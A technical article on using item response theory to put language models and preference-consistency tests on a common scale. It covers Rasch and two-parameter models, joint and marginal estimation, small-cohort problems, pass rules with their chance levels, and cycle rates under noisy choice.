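# Item response theory for putting AI models and consistency tests on one scale

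## Why consistency scores need a common scale

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that use a single table of passes and fails to estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. Examination boards use it for tests such as the GRE and the TOEFL. Over the past decade, researchers have applied it to AI, where the test-takers are language models and the questions come from benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models.

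Most of that work concerns questions with a right answer. Consistency tests instead check whether a model's answers agree with each other. For example, a model might be asked to choose between A and B, then between B and C, then between A and C. If it picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, its choices are inconsistent, regardless of which option is best. Researchers run such tests on both small and large models and usually compare the results as raw percentages. A given percentage probably doesn't mean the same thing for a weak model as for a strong one, and IRT is an obvious method to try for making the scores comparable.

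### Two things people call coherence

In decision theory, coherence is a property of preferences. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) calls a model's preferences coherent if they are complete (for any two outcomes, the model prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (a model that prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z). When both conditions hold, we can give every outcome a number, its utility, so that the model prefers x to y exactly when x has the higher number. Only the order of these numbers matters, so any rescaling that keeps the order works equally well.

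The typical inconsistency is a cycle. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) gives the example of a model that prefers A to B and B to C, but C to A. No set of utilities can fit these preferences, because A's utility would have to be greater than itself. Mazeika and colleagues drew up 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. They then sampled triples of outcomes and counted how often the choices formed a cycle. They report that cycles become less common as models grow.

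The other sense of coherence concerns mistakes. Suppose a model gets the same multiple-choice question thirty times, and the right answer is B. If it answers C every time, all of its error is bias. If its answers scatter over A, C and D, much of the error is variance. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split a model's error into squared bias and variance, and define error-incoherence as the variance, summed over all questions, divided by the total error. It runs from 0, where the model answers each question the same way every time, to 1, where all of the error is variance. Because it is a share of the error, a model can make fewer errors than another and still be more error-incoherent. In their data, whether the share rises or falls with model size depends on how hard the questions are.

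A model can be repeatable without having consistent preferences, and the reverse is also possible. If a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A on each of a hundred runs, it repeats itself perfectly but its preferences are cyclic. Another model may waver from run to run between options it values almost equally, while its average choices follow a consistent order. Measuring bias also requires a target, which is why Hägele and colleagues worked mainly with tasks that have one. A preference question has no correct answer, so a test can only pass or fail a set of linked choices, such as three choices that should not form a cycle or two that should agree after the options swap places. Preference consistency is therefore harder to put on a scale than repeatability.

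### Why raw scores mislead

A weak model may contradict itself for reasons that have little to do with what it values. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects, and put the correct answer in position A for every question, then in B, C and D. A model that answers on content alone would get the same score each time. The score of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, varied by 56.9 points when the prompt included five worked examples, by 15.3 without them, and by 5.1 when the prompt told it to think step by step. The score of GPT-5.2, a far larger model, varied by only 2.2 to 3.6 points across the same three prompts, but by 20.8 points on the Chinese version of the benchmark.

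Those are questions of fact, but the same habit would also distort a preference test. A model that always picks the first option would produce a cycle every time on the pairs (A, B), (B, C), (C, A), and never on (A, B), (B, C), (A, C). Its consistency score would be 0% or 100% depending on the layout, and neither score would reflect its preferences. Mazeika and colleagues guard against this by presenting each pair in both orders and pooling the answers, so that such a model would appear indifferent.

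Letting the model reason first is a less reliable way to reduce position bias. Step-by-step prompting reduced the bias for almost all the models that Li and colleagues ran on MMLU in English. But in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), reasoning did not reliably remove it from the economic choices of four small models, each with 8 or 9 billion parameters. The estimated effect of position rose from 0.172 to 2.628 in Llama 3.1 and changed direction in Qwen 3, from 0.305 to −1.141. A prompt change that improves consistency on one test may therefore reduce it on another.

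A cycle may also occur because a model switches between different orderings, not because it slips. Chawla and colleagues fitted choices from seven models on four tasks and found that a mixture of several orderings, each consistent in itself, often explained the contradictions better than a single ordering plus noise. So a misread question, a habit of favoring one answer position, a near-tie, or a switch between two sets of priorities could all produce the same low score.

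Strong models have the reverse problem, because a high score can be easy to get. Even a coin-flipper passes the three-choice test on 75% of triples, since only two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. Budget tests have a similar weakness. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a budget to divide between two goods at various prices, and checked whether its choices could all come from one fixed set of preferences. On an index where 1 means no contradiction, the model averaged above 0.997 in all four areas (risk, time, social preferences and food), better than people in comparable experiments. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that these tasks involved only two goods and rather few budgets, and that richer tasks may be more demanding. It also notes that the tests had enough power for what Chen and colleagues wanted to know. But they are no use for telling GPT-3.5, by now a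 very old model, apart from a better one, because its scores leave less than 0.003 of the scale above them.

### Ability and difficulty on one line

IRT starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each item. An item is a single question or a set of linked choices scored together. Each cell holds a 1 for a pass or a 0 for a fail, and a model's raw score is the average of its row. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) observes that this average gives every item the same weight, whether nearly every model passes it or it sharply separates one model from another.

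Instead of averaging, IRT gives a formula for the chance of a 1 in each cell. The simplest version is the Rasch, or one-parameter logistic, model:

P = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and the function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The chance of passing depends only on the gap θ − b. In IRT, an item's difficulty is the ability at which a test-taker passes it half the time.

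Take two models, one at θ = 0 and one at θ = 2, and two kinds of item, easy ones at b = −2 and hard ones at b = 2. The formula gives these pass rates:

| | Easy items (b = −2) | Hard items (b = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model (θ = 0) | 88% | 12% |
| Stronger model (θ = 2) | 98% | 50% |

The same two models can score 10 points apart on an easy test and 38 points apart on a hard one. If the weaker model takes the easy test and the stronger model takes the hard one, they score 88% and 50%, so ranking them by raw score puts them in the wrong order.

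The ratio of the two models' odds does stay the same, where the odds are the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing. On easy items the odds are about 7.4 to 1 for the weaker model and 54.6 to 1 for the stronger. On hard items they are 0.135 to 1 and 1 to 1. The stronger model's odds are about 7.4 times the weaker one's in both cases. That ratio is e², or e raised to the difference in ability, because the difficulty b cancels out. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI, explains that this cancellation, known as specific objectivity, makes it possible to compare models that took different items. The cancellation holds only to the extent that the Rasch formula fits the data.

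Often it doesn't quite fit, because some items separate strong from weak models better than others. Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues, in *Making Sense of Item Response Theory in Machine Learning*, give a helpful case. Suppose only 10% of systems solve a certain problem. If those are the most competent 10%, the problem is hard and also useful for telling systems apart. If they are a random 10%, solving it is no sign of competence. The failure rate is 90% either way. The two-parameter logistic model adds a number, discrimination (a), to capture the difference:

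P = σ(a(θ − b))

When a is larger, the chance of passing rises more steeply around the item's difficulty. For a model one unit above an item's difficulty, the chance of passing is 62% when a = 0.5, 73% when a = 1 and 88% when a = 2. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted this formula to eight safety benchmarks and found that discrimination (a) varied roughly tenfold within each benchmark.

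Under the Rasch formula, the number of items a model passed contains all the information its answers give about θ. With the extra parameter, discriminations can differ between items, so the count is no longer enough and each pass has to be weighted by the item's a. The cancellation is also only partial, so a given difference in ability changes the odds more on some items than on others, although the stronger model is still more likely to pass each item.

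*Joint Estimation* defines "ability" as performance within a particular domain and test procedure, not as general intelligence. In a consistency test, the ability parameter θ would stand for something like a model's tendency to make choices that fit together under that test's prompts, so a model could score very high and still have terrible preferences.

### From school examinations to language models

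The mathematics of item response theory (IRT) began with comparisons between things. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that the chance of someone judging one stimulus greater than another depends on the distance between the two on a line, with some random error. Frederic Lord's 1952 model put a test-taker and a test question on such a line. *Item Response Theory* (Sijtsma and Junker, 2006) shows that Lord's formula is essentially Thurstone's with a person in place of one of the stimuli. Lord used the cumulative normal curve. Allan Birnbaum worked out logistic versions with a discrimination parameter in the late 1950s, and the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the one-parameter model in 1960. Large testing programmes hardly used IRT before the 1980s, partly because they lacked computing power, but nearly all of them use it now.

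Item response theory (IRT) reached machine learning in the mid-2010s. At a 2016 conference, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues treated 128 classifiers (programs that sort data into categories) as the test-takers and individual data points as the items. Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016) applied the method to language processing, by their own account for the first time, in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Nearly a thousand crowd workers labelled an easier set of 90 sentence pairs, and about as many labelled a harder set. The researchers fitted IRT models to the workers' answers and then placed a neural network on the resulting scales.

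The network's results resemble the worked example above. On contradictions, its accuracy fell from 87.9% on the easier kind of item to 78.9% on the harder kind, while its estimated ability was 1.54 on one scale and 1.78 on the other. On neutral pairs, accuracy fell from 88% to 83%, and estimated ability was 0.42 and 0.44. The network got 96.5% of the easier "follows from" items right, but its estimated ability was −0.13, slightly below the average worker's, because nearly everybody gets those items right. These results are good evidence that accuracy depends on the test, but weaker evidence that estimated ability stays the same across tests. Lalor and colleagues calibrated the two sets separately, on two groups of workers, so the match between ability estimates means little unless the groups were about equally able.

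Later work calibrates items on AI models' own answers. In the 2020s, tinyBenchmarks and metabench used IRT to shrink well-known leaderboards to 1% to 3% of their questions, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers from up to 192 language models to 5,255 safety prompts.

### What a common scale would offer

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have calibrated preference-consistency items across many models in this way. The benefits below have some support on benchmarks where every answer is right or wrong, but they remain unproven for preferences.

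A common scale would let test designers estimate difficulty instead of guessing it. A designer of consistency tests can suppose that near-ties are harder than lopsided choices, or that long descriptions are harder than short ones, but can't directly tell whether these items are harder for models, or by how much. A calibrated scale bases the estimates on models' answers. An item gets a high difficulty, b, when few models pass it, and a high discrimination, a, when the models that pass it are those that pass most of the other items. The estimates will be rough. *Joint Estimation* cautions that tens or hundreds of models give much less precise item values than the large samples available in human testing.

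A common scale would also allow models to be compared on items that are equally difficult relative to their abilities. For example, a model at θ = 0 facing an item at b = 0 and a model at θ = 2 facing an item at b = 2 both have an ability–difficulty gap of zero. The Rasch formula puts both at a 50% chance of passing, so comparing pass rates would be pointless. It would be more useful to compare behavior the formula doesn't predict, such as whether each model fails in the same way on every run.

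A common scale could also make tests shorter. An item at b = −2 gives little information about a model at θ = 2, which will pass it 98% of the time. A better test picks items close to the model's own level. Different models then get different items, so comparing them is fair only if the items share a scale. On several safety benchmarks, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recovered the full-test score from roughly ten items chosen this way, shortening the tests by 97% to 99%. Preference tests have even more to gain because the number of possible questions grows so fast. With 500 outcomes, there are 124,750 pairs, even before swapping the order or repeating questions. Mazeika and colleagues already choose pairs adaptively for this reason, but they do it to estimate one model's utilities at a time, not to place several models on the same consistency scale.

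## How difficulty and ability are estimated together

Nobody can observe a model's ability or an item's difficulty directly, so IRT estimates both from the same table of passes and fails. The two estimates depend on each other, because an item counts as hard if able models fail it, and a model counts as able if it passes hard items. IRT therefore searches for the combination of abilities and difficulties that would make the observed table most probable.

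### The likelihood of a table

In the earlier example, the weaker model had an 88% chance of passing an easy item and a 12% chance of passing a hard one. The chance of a row in which it passes the easy item and fails the hard one is 0.88 × 0.88, or about 77%. The chance of the opposite row, a fail on the easy item and a pass on the hard one, is 0.12 × 0.12, or about 1.4%. Multiplying these chances assumes local independence, meaning that answers to different items are unrelated once we know the model's ability.

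Doing the same for every row gives the likelihood of the whole table. Software works with its logarithm, because a sum is easier to handle than a product of thousands of small numbers:

log L = Σ [x log P + (1 − x) log(1 − P)]

The sum runs over all cells. In each cell, x is the 1 or 0 recorded there, and P is the chance that the model passes the item, given the model's θ and the item's a and b. The best estimates make log L as large as possible.

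At that maximum, under the Rasch formula, the predicted chances of passing a given item, added up over all models, must equal the number of models that passed it. Likewise, a model's predicted chances, added up over all items, must equal the number of items it passed. The two-parameter formula weights each answer by the item's discrimination, so the condition for a model's ability is Σ a(x − P) = 0, summed over items.

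One way to search for the maximum is to alternate between abilities and items, as *Joint Estimation* does. It starts from rough values based on raw scores, improves the abilities while holding the item values fixed, then improves the item values while holding the abilities fixed, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. Because *a* multiplies θ, the likelihood can have several peaks, so the algorithm may stop at one that isn't the highest.

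The matching condition can't be met for an item that every model passes. If all 192 models pass, each P is still below 1 for any finite difficulty b, so the predicted passes add up to less than 192, and the fit keeps improving as b decreases towards minus infinity. The item also doesn't help rank the models, since they all have the same result on it. An item that every model fails has the same problems, except that b increases towards plus infinity.

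### Choosing a zero and a unit

Even the highest peak isn't unique. Add 10 to every ability and every difficulty, and every gap θ − b stays the same, so every predicted probability does too. The two-parameter formula also allows stretching: double all the abilities and difficulties, halve all the discriminations, and a(θ − b) doesn't change. In general, for any number m and any positive number s, the replacements

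θ → (θ − m)/s, b → (b − m)/s, a → s·a

leave the likelihood exactly as it was. Celsius and Fahrenheit can describe the same weather for the same reason, and more data can't remove the freedom. A mirror image with every sign reversed fits equally well too, so researchers usually require discriminations to be non-negative. With that rule in place, and provided the models aren't all equally able, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, prove that the pass probabilities determine the order of the abilities, though not the numbers themselves.

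The researcher therefore has to pick a zero and a unit by convention. A common choice is to assume that the abilities in the cohort (the set of models whose answers go into the calibration) follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Another is to constrain the items, for example by making their average intercept zero. For its analysis of MMLU, *Joint Estimation* standardized abilities separately for each subject, using one large reference group of models, so a model's θ in law and its θ in physics are on different scales.

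Under the bell-curve convention, θ = 1 means one standard deviation above the average of this cohort. If someone adds twenty strong models and refits, the older models' ability estimates fall although their behavior hasn't changed. The unit of the scale also depends on the cohort's spread, so a gap θ − b of 1 between ability and difficulty in one calibration may be a gap of 0.5 in another. If two laboratories each calibrate a consistency test on their own models, their numbers can't be compared directly unless the two calibrations share some items or models.

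### Calibrating eight safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues give the fullest account of a calibration on language models' behavior. They tested 192 chat models with 1 billion to about a trillion parameters, including open-weight families and models available only through an API. Each model answered each prompt once at temperature zero, which selects the most probable next token at each step. Each benchmark's own judge, which was a string match, a trained classifier or another language model, then scored the answers. A pass meant refusing a harmful request on most benchmarks, answering a harmless one on OR-Bench-Hard, and answering truthfully on TruthfulQA. The researchers dropped items without answers and items on which all models scored the same, leaving 5,067 of the original 5,255.

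A single answer is noisy even at temperature zero. When the researchers queried some of the same API endpoints again, the median endpoint's results changed on 2.8% of the items in Do-Not-Answer, a benchmark of harmful requests. The figure was 25% on TruthfulQA, where the judge checks whether a similarity score crosses a threshold.

They fitted each benchmark separately by marginal maximum likelihood. The alternating method described above has to estimate one more ability for every model it adds, and errors in the abilities leak into the items. Marginal maximum likelihood takes the abilities out of the search. For each model, it averages the probability of the whole row of answers over all the abilities the model might have, weighted by the bell curve φ:

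L = Π ∫ Pr(row | θ) φ(θ) dθ

The product runs over models, and only the item values a and b are left to estimate. The usual algorithm computes the probability of each ability level for each model under the current item values, refits the item values with each model spread over the levels according to those probabilities, and repeats. Once the item values stop changing, each model's ability estimate is the most probable value given its answers and the bell curve.

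With few models, this procedure can produce absurd discrimination estimates. For example, suppose four models have abilities of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the top two pass an item of difficulty 0 while the bottom two fail it. The probability of this pattern is 0.26 with a discrimination (a) of 1, 0.77 with a = 4, and 0.99 with a = 10. A steeper curve always fits this pattern better, so the best estimate of a is infinite.

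A clean split like this can easily be luck. Suppose only one model in a cohort of twelve passes an item, and does so by chance. The lucky model has a one-in-twelve chance of being the strongest, in which case the item appears to identify high ability perfectly. In a cohort of 192, the chance is one in 192. But a benchmark has hundreds of items, and anyone who selects the most discriminating ones will select the lucky splits first.

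Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dealt with this by adding priors, a log-normal one on discrimination and a normal one on the item's intercept. A prior acts as a penalty that grows as an estimate moves away from typical values, so beyond some point a steeper curve costs more than it gains. To check the effect, they divided the models at random into two halves, fitted each half separately, took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half, and measured how much of that discrimination was left in the second. These are the averages over ten random splits:

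| Benchmark | Kept without priors | Kept with priors |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

The figures without priors are bad, even though each half contained far more models than most studies have. The figures with priors need care because a prior pulls the estimates in both halves towards the same value, which raises the share kept even if the items are no better measured. A prior strong enough to force every a to 1 would keep 100%, however poorly the items were measured. The researchers do note that the priors left most of the estimates unchanged. Better evidence is that short tests built from the chosen items predicted the full scores of models outside the calibration more accurately than random items did.

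The evidence for separate discriminations is also mixed. Likelihood-ratio tests and AIC, which adds a fixed penalty for each extra parameter, reject equal discriminations on all eight benchmarks. BIC, whose penalty per parameter grows with the number of models, favors the one-parameter formula on seven of the eight. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute this to BIC's heavy penalty and point to the roughly tenfold spread in fitted discrimination. But noise also spreads estimates out, and the split-half test shows that the estimates were very noisy before the team added priors.

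They also tried formulas with more parameters. The three-parameter version adds a floor, for models that pass by guessing or because the judge is lenient, and the four-parameter version adds a ceiling below 100%. By AIC, the floor helped only on HarmBench, and the ceiling didn't help on any benchmark. The four-parameter formula includes the three-parameter one as a special case, so its maximum likelihood can't be lower. On several benchmarks the fitted likelihood was lower, which means the optimizer was failing to find the maximum with about 170 models.

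### Sampling, approximation and neural networks

Marginal maximum likelihood gives one best value for each item, while Bayesian sampling (Markov chain Monte Carlo, or MCMC) gives a spread of values. MCMC draws thousands of complete sets of abilities and item values, roughly in proportion to how well each set fits the table and the priors. The variation among the draws measures the uncertainty. The method is slow because each draw requires a calculation over the whole table.

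Variational inference is a faster way to approximate the full Bayesian answer. It assumes that the uncertainty has a simple shape, typically a bell curve for each unknown, and adjusts the centers and widths to match that answer as closely as possible. *Variational Item Response Theory* (2020) also trained a network to estimate ability directly from a row of answers, and found its method much faster than earlier Bayesian ones with no loss of accuracy. *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns* (2019) used variational inference because marginal maximum likelihood couldn't handle its larger data sets.

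In simulations by Qu and colleagues, py-irt, a widely used variational package, was substantially less accurate than the alternatives. But on real leaderboard data from 2,211 models, a standard program for marginal maximum likelihood failed to converge on the four of six benchmarks that had more than a thousand items. Qu and colleagues' own method treats the problem as a series of least-squares fits and ran 41 to 86 times faster than the quickest competitor.

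Neural estimators go furthest from the classical setting. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, built one called PSN-IRT out of two small networks. One turns a model's identity into an ability, the other turns an item's identity into four numbers, and both feed the four-parameter formula

P = c + (d − c) σ(a(θ − b))

where c is the floor and d the ceiling. They fitted it to 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks using only 12 models, eight strong ones and four that they added because they were weak. PSN-IRT predicted 80% of held-out answers correctly, against 71% to 72% for four conventional ways of fitting the same formula. When they split the test data in two and ranked the models on each part, the two rankings agreed perfectly. Three of the conventional methods scored 0.97 on the same check, which for 12 models amounts to a single pair in the wrong order.

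These results are about predicting answers and ranking models, and neither requires good estimates for individual items. Twelve models can produce only 4,096 different columns of passes and fails. With 41,871 items, that is more than ten items per possible column on average, and no method that uses only the table can tell items with identical columns apart. Zhou and colleagues checked the item values by retraining on random subsets of the items, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.95 with the full fit. But they used the same 12 models each time, so the check doesn't show how the values would change with a different 12, which is the main worry with so few models.

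*Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) added error bars to this estimator, using the same 12 models and 29,309 of the items. Only 2 of the 66 pairs of models came out as confidently different. It is hard to believe that so few pairs differ, since the models include both Vicuna-7B and DeepSeek-V3, and with that many items even a two-point difference in accuracy is well beyond chance. The wide error bars probably come more from the approximation than from the models' answers. A more useful finding is that the stated uncertainty was badly off when discrimination and difficulty were both allowed to vary. Ten times more data didn't help, but holding discrimination fixed largely solved the problem.

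### How few models are too few

Researchers can check an estimator against the true values only in a simulation, where they set those values themselves. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) took item values and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks and generated tables of answers under three IRT formulas. They fitted the tables by marginal maximum likelihood, MCMC, variational inference and the pseudo-Siamese network behind PSN-IRT, over 18,000 conditions in all. Classical estimators can become infeasible on large benchmarks. Scalable ones still return an answer, but the item estimates and rankings can be unreliable when there are few models or their abilities don't follow a bell curve.

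Clustering harms the estimates for much the same reason as a small cohort. Suppose that half the models are small and weak and half are large and strong, with none in between. An item whose difficulty falls in the gap tends to split the two groups cleanly, so its estimated discrimination grows without limit, however many models each group contains. The assumed bell curve is also wrong, because it puts most of the models in the middle, where there are none. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) lets abilities be skewed or fall into several clumps, which removes the second problem but not the first, because there are still no models in the gap.

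*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reports that the usual advice from human testing is to have at least 200 test-takers for a stable two-parameter fit. The study had only 15 models, and its two-parameter fit never converged, even with a penalty on discrimination (a). Discriminations stayed modest, with a maximum of 1.70, but abilities (θ) ranged from −15.9 to +11.1 and difficulties (b) from −31.9 to +25.2. Penalizing a alone doesn't prevent this stretching, because making a smaller and θ and b larger reduces the penalty without changing the predictions. The one-parameter fit to the same data converged and kept the models in their original order.

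*Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) used IRT with 18 models to estimate how similar items are to each other. When it refitted IRT on different subsets of those models, the correlation between the resulting similarities ranged from 0.30 to 0.92 across benchmarks and was below 0.7 on many of them.

There is a more hopeful case. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) fitted a one-parameter model by Bayesian sampling and judged 12 models sufficient for stable difficulty estimates. It chose them deliberately, one from each interval of a capability ranking plus a few extra from the top and bottom, and it asked for only one number per item. Both choices help a lot. Even so, a dozen models put a limit on precision. A pass/fail answer is most informative when its chance is 50%, and from this it follows that, without a prior, the standard error of a Rasch difficulty can't be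 much smaller than 2/√N, where N is the number of models:

| Models (N) | Smallest standard error of a difficulty |
|---|---|
| 12 | 0.58 |
| 30 | 0.37 |
| 192 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 |

These are best cases because they assume that every model's ability is known and equals the item's difficulty. With 12 models, an item estimated at b = 0 could easily have a true difficulty of −1 or 1. That is precise enough to separate very easy items from very hard ones, but not to rank items of similar difficulty.

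In simulations, *Joint Estimation* found that the error in item values shrinks roughly as 1/√N and the error in abilities as 1/√J, where J is the number of items. A developer can usually write more items but can't easily find more models, so a study may rank its models well while providing little information about any single question.

### What answer probabilities add

Under pass/fail scoring, a model that gives the right option a probability of 55% and one that gives it 99% both get a 1. *Joint Estimation* keeps the difference by using the probabilities that some evaluation systems report for each option of a multiple-choice question. It divides the right option's probability by the total for all the options to get a number q between 0 and 1, which replaces x in the formula for log L. The matching condition becomes Σ a(q − P) = 0, so the same algorithm works for q as for passes and fails,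 and one fit can include models with either kind of score. This method, called fractional-response estimation, assumes only that q equals P on average.

The gain comes from lower noise. If the chance of a pass is 0.6, a single pass/fail score has a standard deviation of 0.49. In the simulations, q had a standard deviation of about 0.11 at the same point, which the researchers chose based on how much reported probabilities fluctuate in practice. Probabilities also prevent the runaway discriminations, since an infinitely steep curve can't fit values strictly between 0 and 1. An item that every model passes may become useful again if some models have a 55% chance of passing it and others 99%.

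Adding 50 models with probabilities to 100 simulated models with pass/fail scores improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 models with pass/fail scores. But adding pass/fail models to 100 models with probabilities at first made the item estimates worse, because the method gives the noisy pass/fail scores the same weight as the more precise probabilities.

On real MMLU data, 22 models had both answer probabilities and pass/fail scores. With the item values held fixed, the typical error in ability was 0.126 from probabilities and 0.502 from pass/fail scores. The pass/fail scores also tended to give higher abilities. Much of this probably comes from rounding: a model that puts 60% on the right option usually has it as its top choice, so it scores 1 instead of 0.6. The two sources also used different prompts. The two kinds of score can therefore measure different things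 even when they go into one formula. Many current models also reason before they answer, so the probability of their final answer can't be read directly from the next token.

Repeated sampling can overcome that last obstacle. If a model answers the same item twenty times and passes fourteen, the fraction 0.7 is less noisy than any one answer. But *Joint Estimation* points out that asking the same model again doesn't add a test-taker. It makes that model's row more precise, while the item values are still estimated from the same number of models.

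### A consistency test taken by a few dozen related models

Most consistency studies have cohorts of this size. Mazeika and colleagues, for example, compared 23 models. The models are also often related. Even in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' large cohort of 192, 36 came from Alibaba's Qwen family. Related models share training data and tendencies, so they may fail the same items for reasons unrelated to ability. When *Joint Estimation* plotted ability against average score for one MMLU subject, models derived from Mistral mostly formed a separate band.

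This reduces the effective number of models. Suppose that 36 models belong to six families of six, and that answers within a family still correlate at 0.5 after allowing for ability. By the standard formula for clustered samples, the 36 models give about as much information as 10 independent ones, and the smallest possible standard error of a difficulty estimate rises from 0.33 to 0.62. If related models are also close in ability, the scale itself becomes less accurate. According to *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), a study of language models standing in for students, difficulty estimates cover a narrower range and become unreliable, above all for easy items, when test-takers are too alike.

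A design for preference-consistency items has to borrow from this work on other benchmarks. With a few dozen models, the sensible default seems to be the one-parameter formula, or the two-parameter one with strong priors on discrimination. Twelve models from different families and at different levels may well be more useful than thirty closely related ones. Running each set of linked choices many times and recording the share of passes would reduce noise, and would make some items informative even though every model passes them on a single run. The resulting difficulty estimates could sort items into a few broad bands, but couldn't reliably show which of two similar items is harder.

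The split-half test would be an easy way to check all this if each model family were kept in a single half. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues divided their models at random, which puts closely related models in both halves and probably makes the item values look more stable than they are. Keeping families together would better show how the items would behave with models that weren't used in the calibration.

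## Turning consistency tests into scored items

A preference test has no answer key, so its designer has to decide which answers to link into one item and how they must agree to count as a pass. This choice strongly affects the scores, partly because a model with no preferences can pass some kinds of item most of the time.

### Pass rules and chance levels

In the simplest item, a model gets the same question twice and passes if it gives the same answer. Other items change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options or the wording. In a negated item, the model picks the better option and then the worse one, and passes if the two picks differ. An item can also combine several choices. For example, a model can make all three comparisons among three options and pass unless its choices form a cycle. The table shows how two models without preferences would do, one that flips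 a coin and one that always picks the option listed first.

| Item | Passes if | Coin-flipper | Always-first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question twice | same option both times | 50% | 100% |
| Options swapped | same option both times | 50% | 0% |
| Question reworded, same order | same option both times | 50% | 100% |
| Question negated, same order | different options | 50% | 0% |
| Question negated and options swapped | different options | 50% | 100% |
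| Three options, all pairs | no cycle | 75% | depends on the layout |
| Five options, all pairs | no cycle | 12% | depends on the layout |

A model that always picks the first option passes any item that both negates the question and swaps the options, so changing two things at once does not necessarily make an item stricter. The model picks A when asked which is better with A listed first, then picks B when asked which is worse with B listed first, and these answers are consistent.

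The chance of passing a cycle test by guessing falls quickly as options are added. K options require K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, which gives 2^(K(K − 1)/2) possible patterns of answers. Of these, K! contain no cycle. For five options, that is 120 patterns out of 1,024. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, used five-option tests but gave the number of patterns as 2^K. That is correct for three options, but for five it gives only 32 patterns, fewer than the 120 that contain no cycle.

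Deciding what counts as a rewording takes judgment. Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, had eight models choose between pairs drawn from 200 films, and put several versions of the question to four of the models. Asking which film the model preferred, liked more or found closer to its taste produced rankings that correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. Asking which film it would recommend to a general audience produced rankings that correlated with the others at only about 0.3. A consistency test that treated the recommendation question as a rewording would record many failures that are sensible answers to a different question.

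### Graded scores and thresholds

A pass/fail score discards how strongly a model favors an answer. Suppose one model picks A 95% of the time when A comes first and 55% when it comes second, while another picks A 95% of the time in both positions. Both favor A in both orders, so both pass if only the majority answers are compared. A graded score, such as the change in probability between the two orders, distinguishes the two models.

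In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) show how much can depend on the threshold. They gave five models pairs of short descriptions, each of a violation of a different moral principle, such as loyalty or fairness, and asked which was morally worse. They read the probability of each answer from the first token of the model's output. A set of choices passed the lenient rule if a single ranking of the principles matched the model's more probable answer on every pair, and the strict rule if the model also gave each of those answers a probability of at least 90%.

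Of 60 sets, 36 passed the lenient rule and 8 passed the strict one. The lenient result is far better than chance, because each set covered seven principles and coin flips would rank seven principles consistently only 0.24% of the time. GPT-5.2 passed the lenient rule on 10 of its 12 sets and DeepSeek on 9, so the two models look about equal by that measure. Under the strict rule, GPT-5.2 passed 6 and DeepSeek passed none. Both pass rates are needed to see that DeepSeek often had a consistent order but held it weakly.

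Graded scores have chance levels too. Jee and Shaw asked each model the same question ten times and recorded the share of answers that matched the majority. They treated 0.5 as the score for random answers, but 0.5 is the lowest possible score, and a model choosing between two answers at random would average 0.62. This doesn't affect their conclusion, since their models scored between 0.959 and 1.000, but it would matter for a model that scored 0.65.

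### How often a noisy chooser produces a cycle

Cycle tests are the most common way to check preference consistency, and their scores depend heavily on which options the designer puts in. The Bradley–Terry rule, the standard formula for noisy choices between two options, makes this easy to work out:

P(A over B) = σ(λ(u_A − u_B))

Here u_A and u_B are the utilities of the two options, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Rasch formula. The model's choice precision, λ (lambda), is how reliably the model picks the option it values more for a given utility gap.

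Take three options with utilities 2, 1 and 0, and set λ to 1. The model picks A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% of the time, and A over C 88% of the time. If the three answers vary independently, the chance of the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.12, or 6.4%. The chance of the cycle in the other direction is 0.27 × 0.27 × 0.88, which is also 6.4%. Together they give about 13%. Here is the same calculation for other gaps between neighboring options:

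| Utility gap between neighbors (λ = 1) | Cycle rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 21% |
| 1 | 13% |
| 2 | 2.8% |
| 3 | 0.4% |

The formula depends only on the product of λ and the gap, so a model with λ = 3 and gaps of 1 has the same cycle rate, 0.4%, as a model with λ = 1 and gaps of 3. If a large model produces fewer cycles than a small one, it may be choosing more precisely, or it may place these particular options further apart in value, and we can't tell which from the cycle rate alone.

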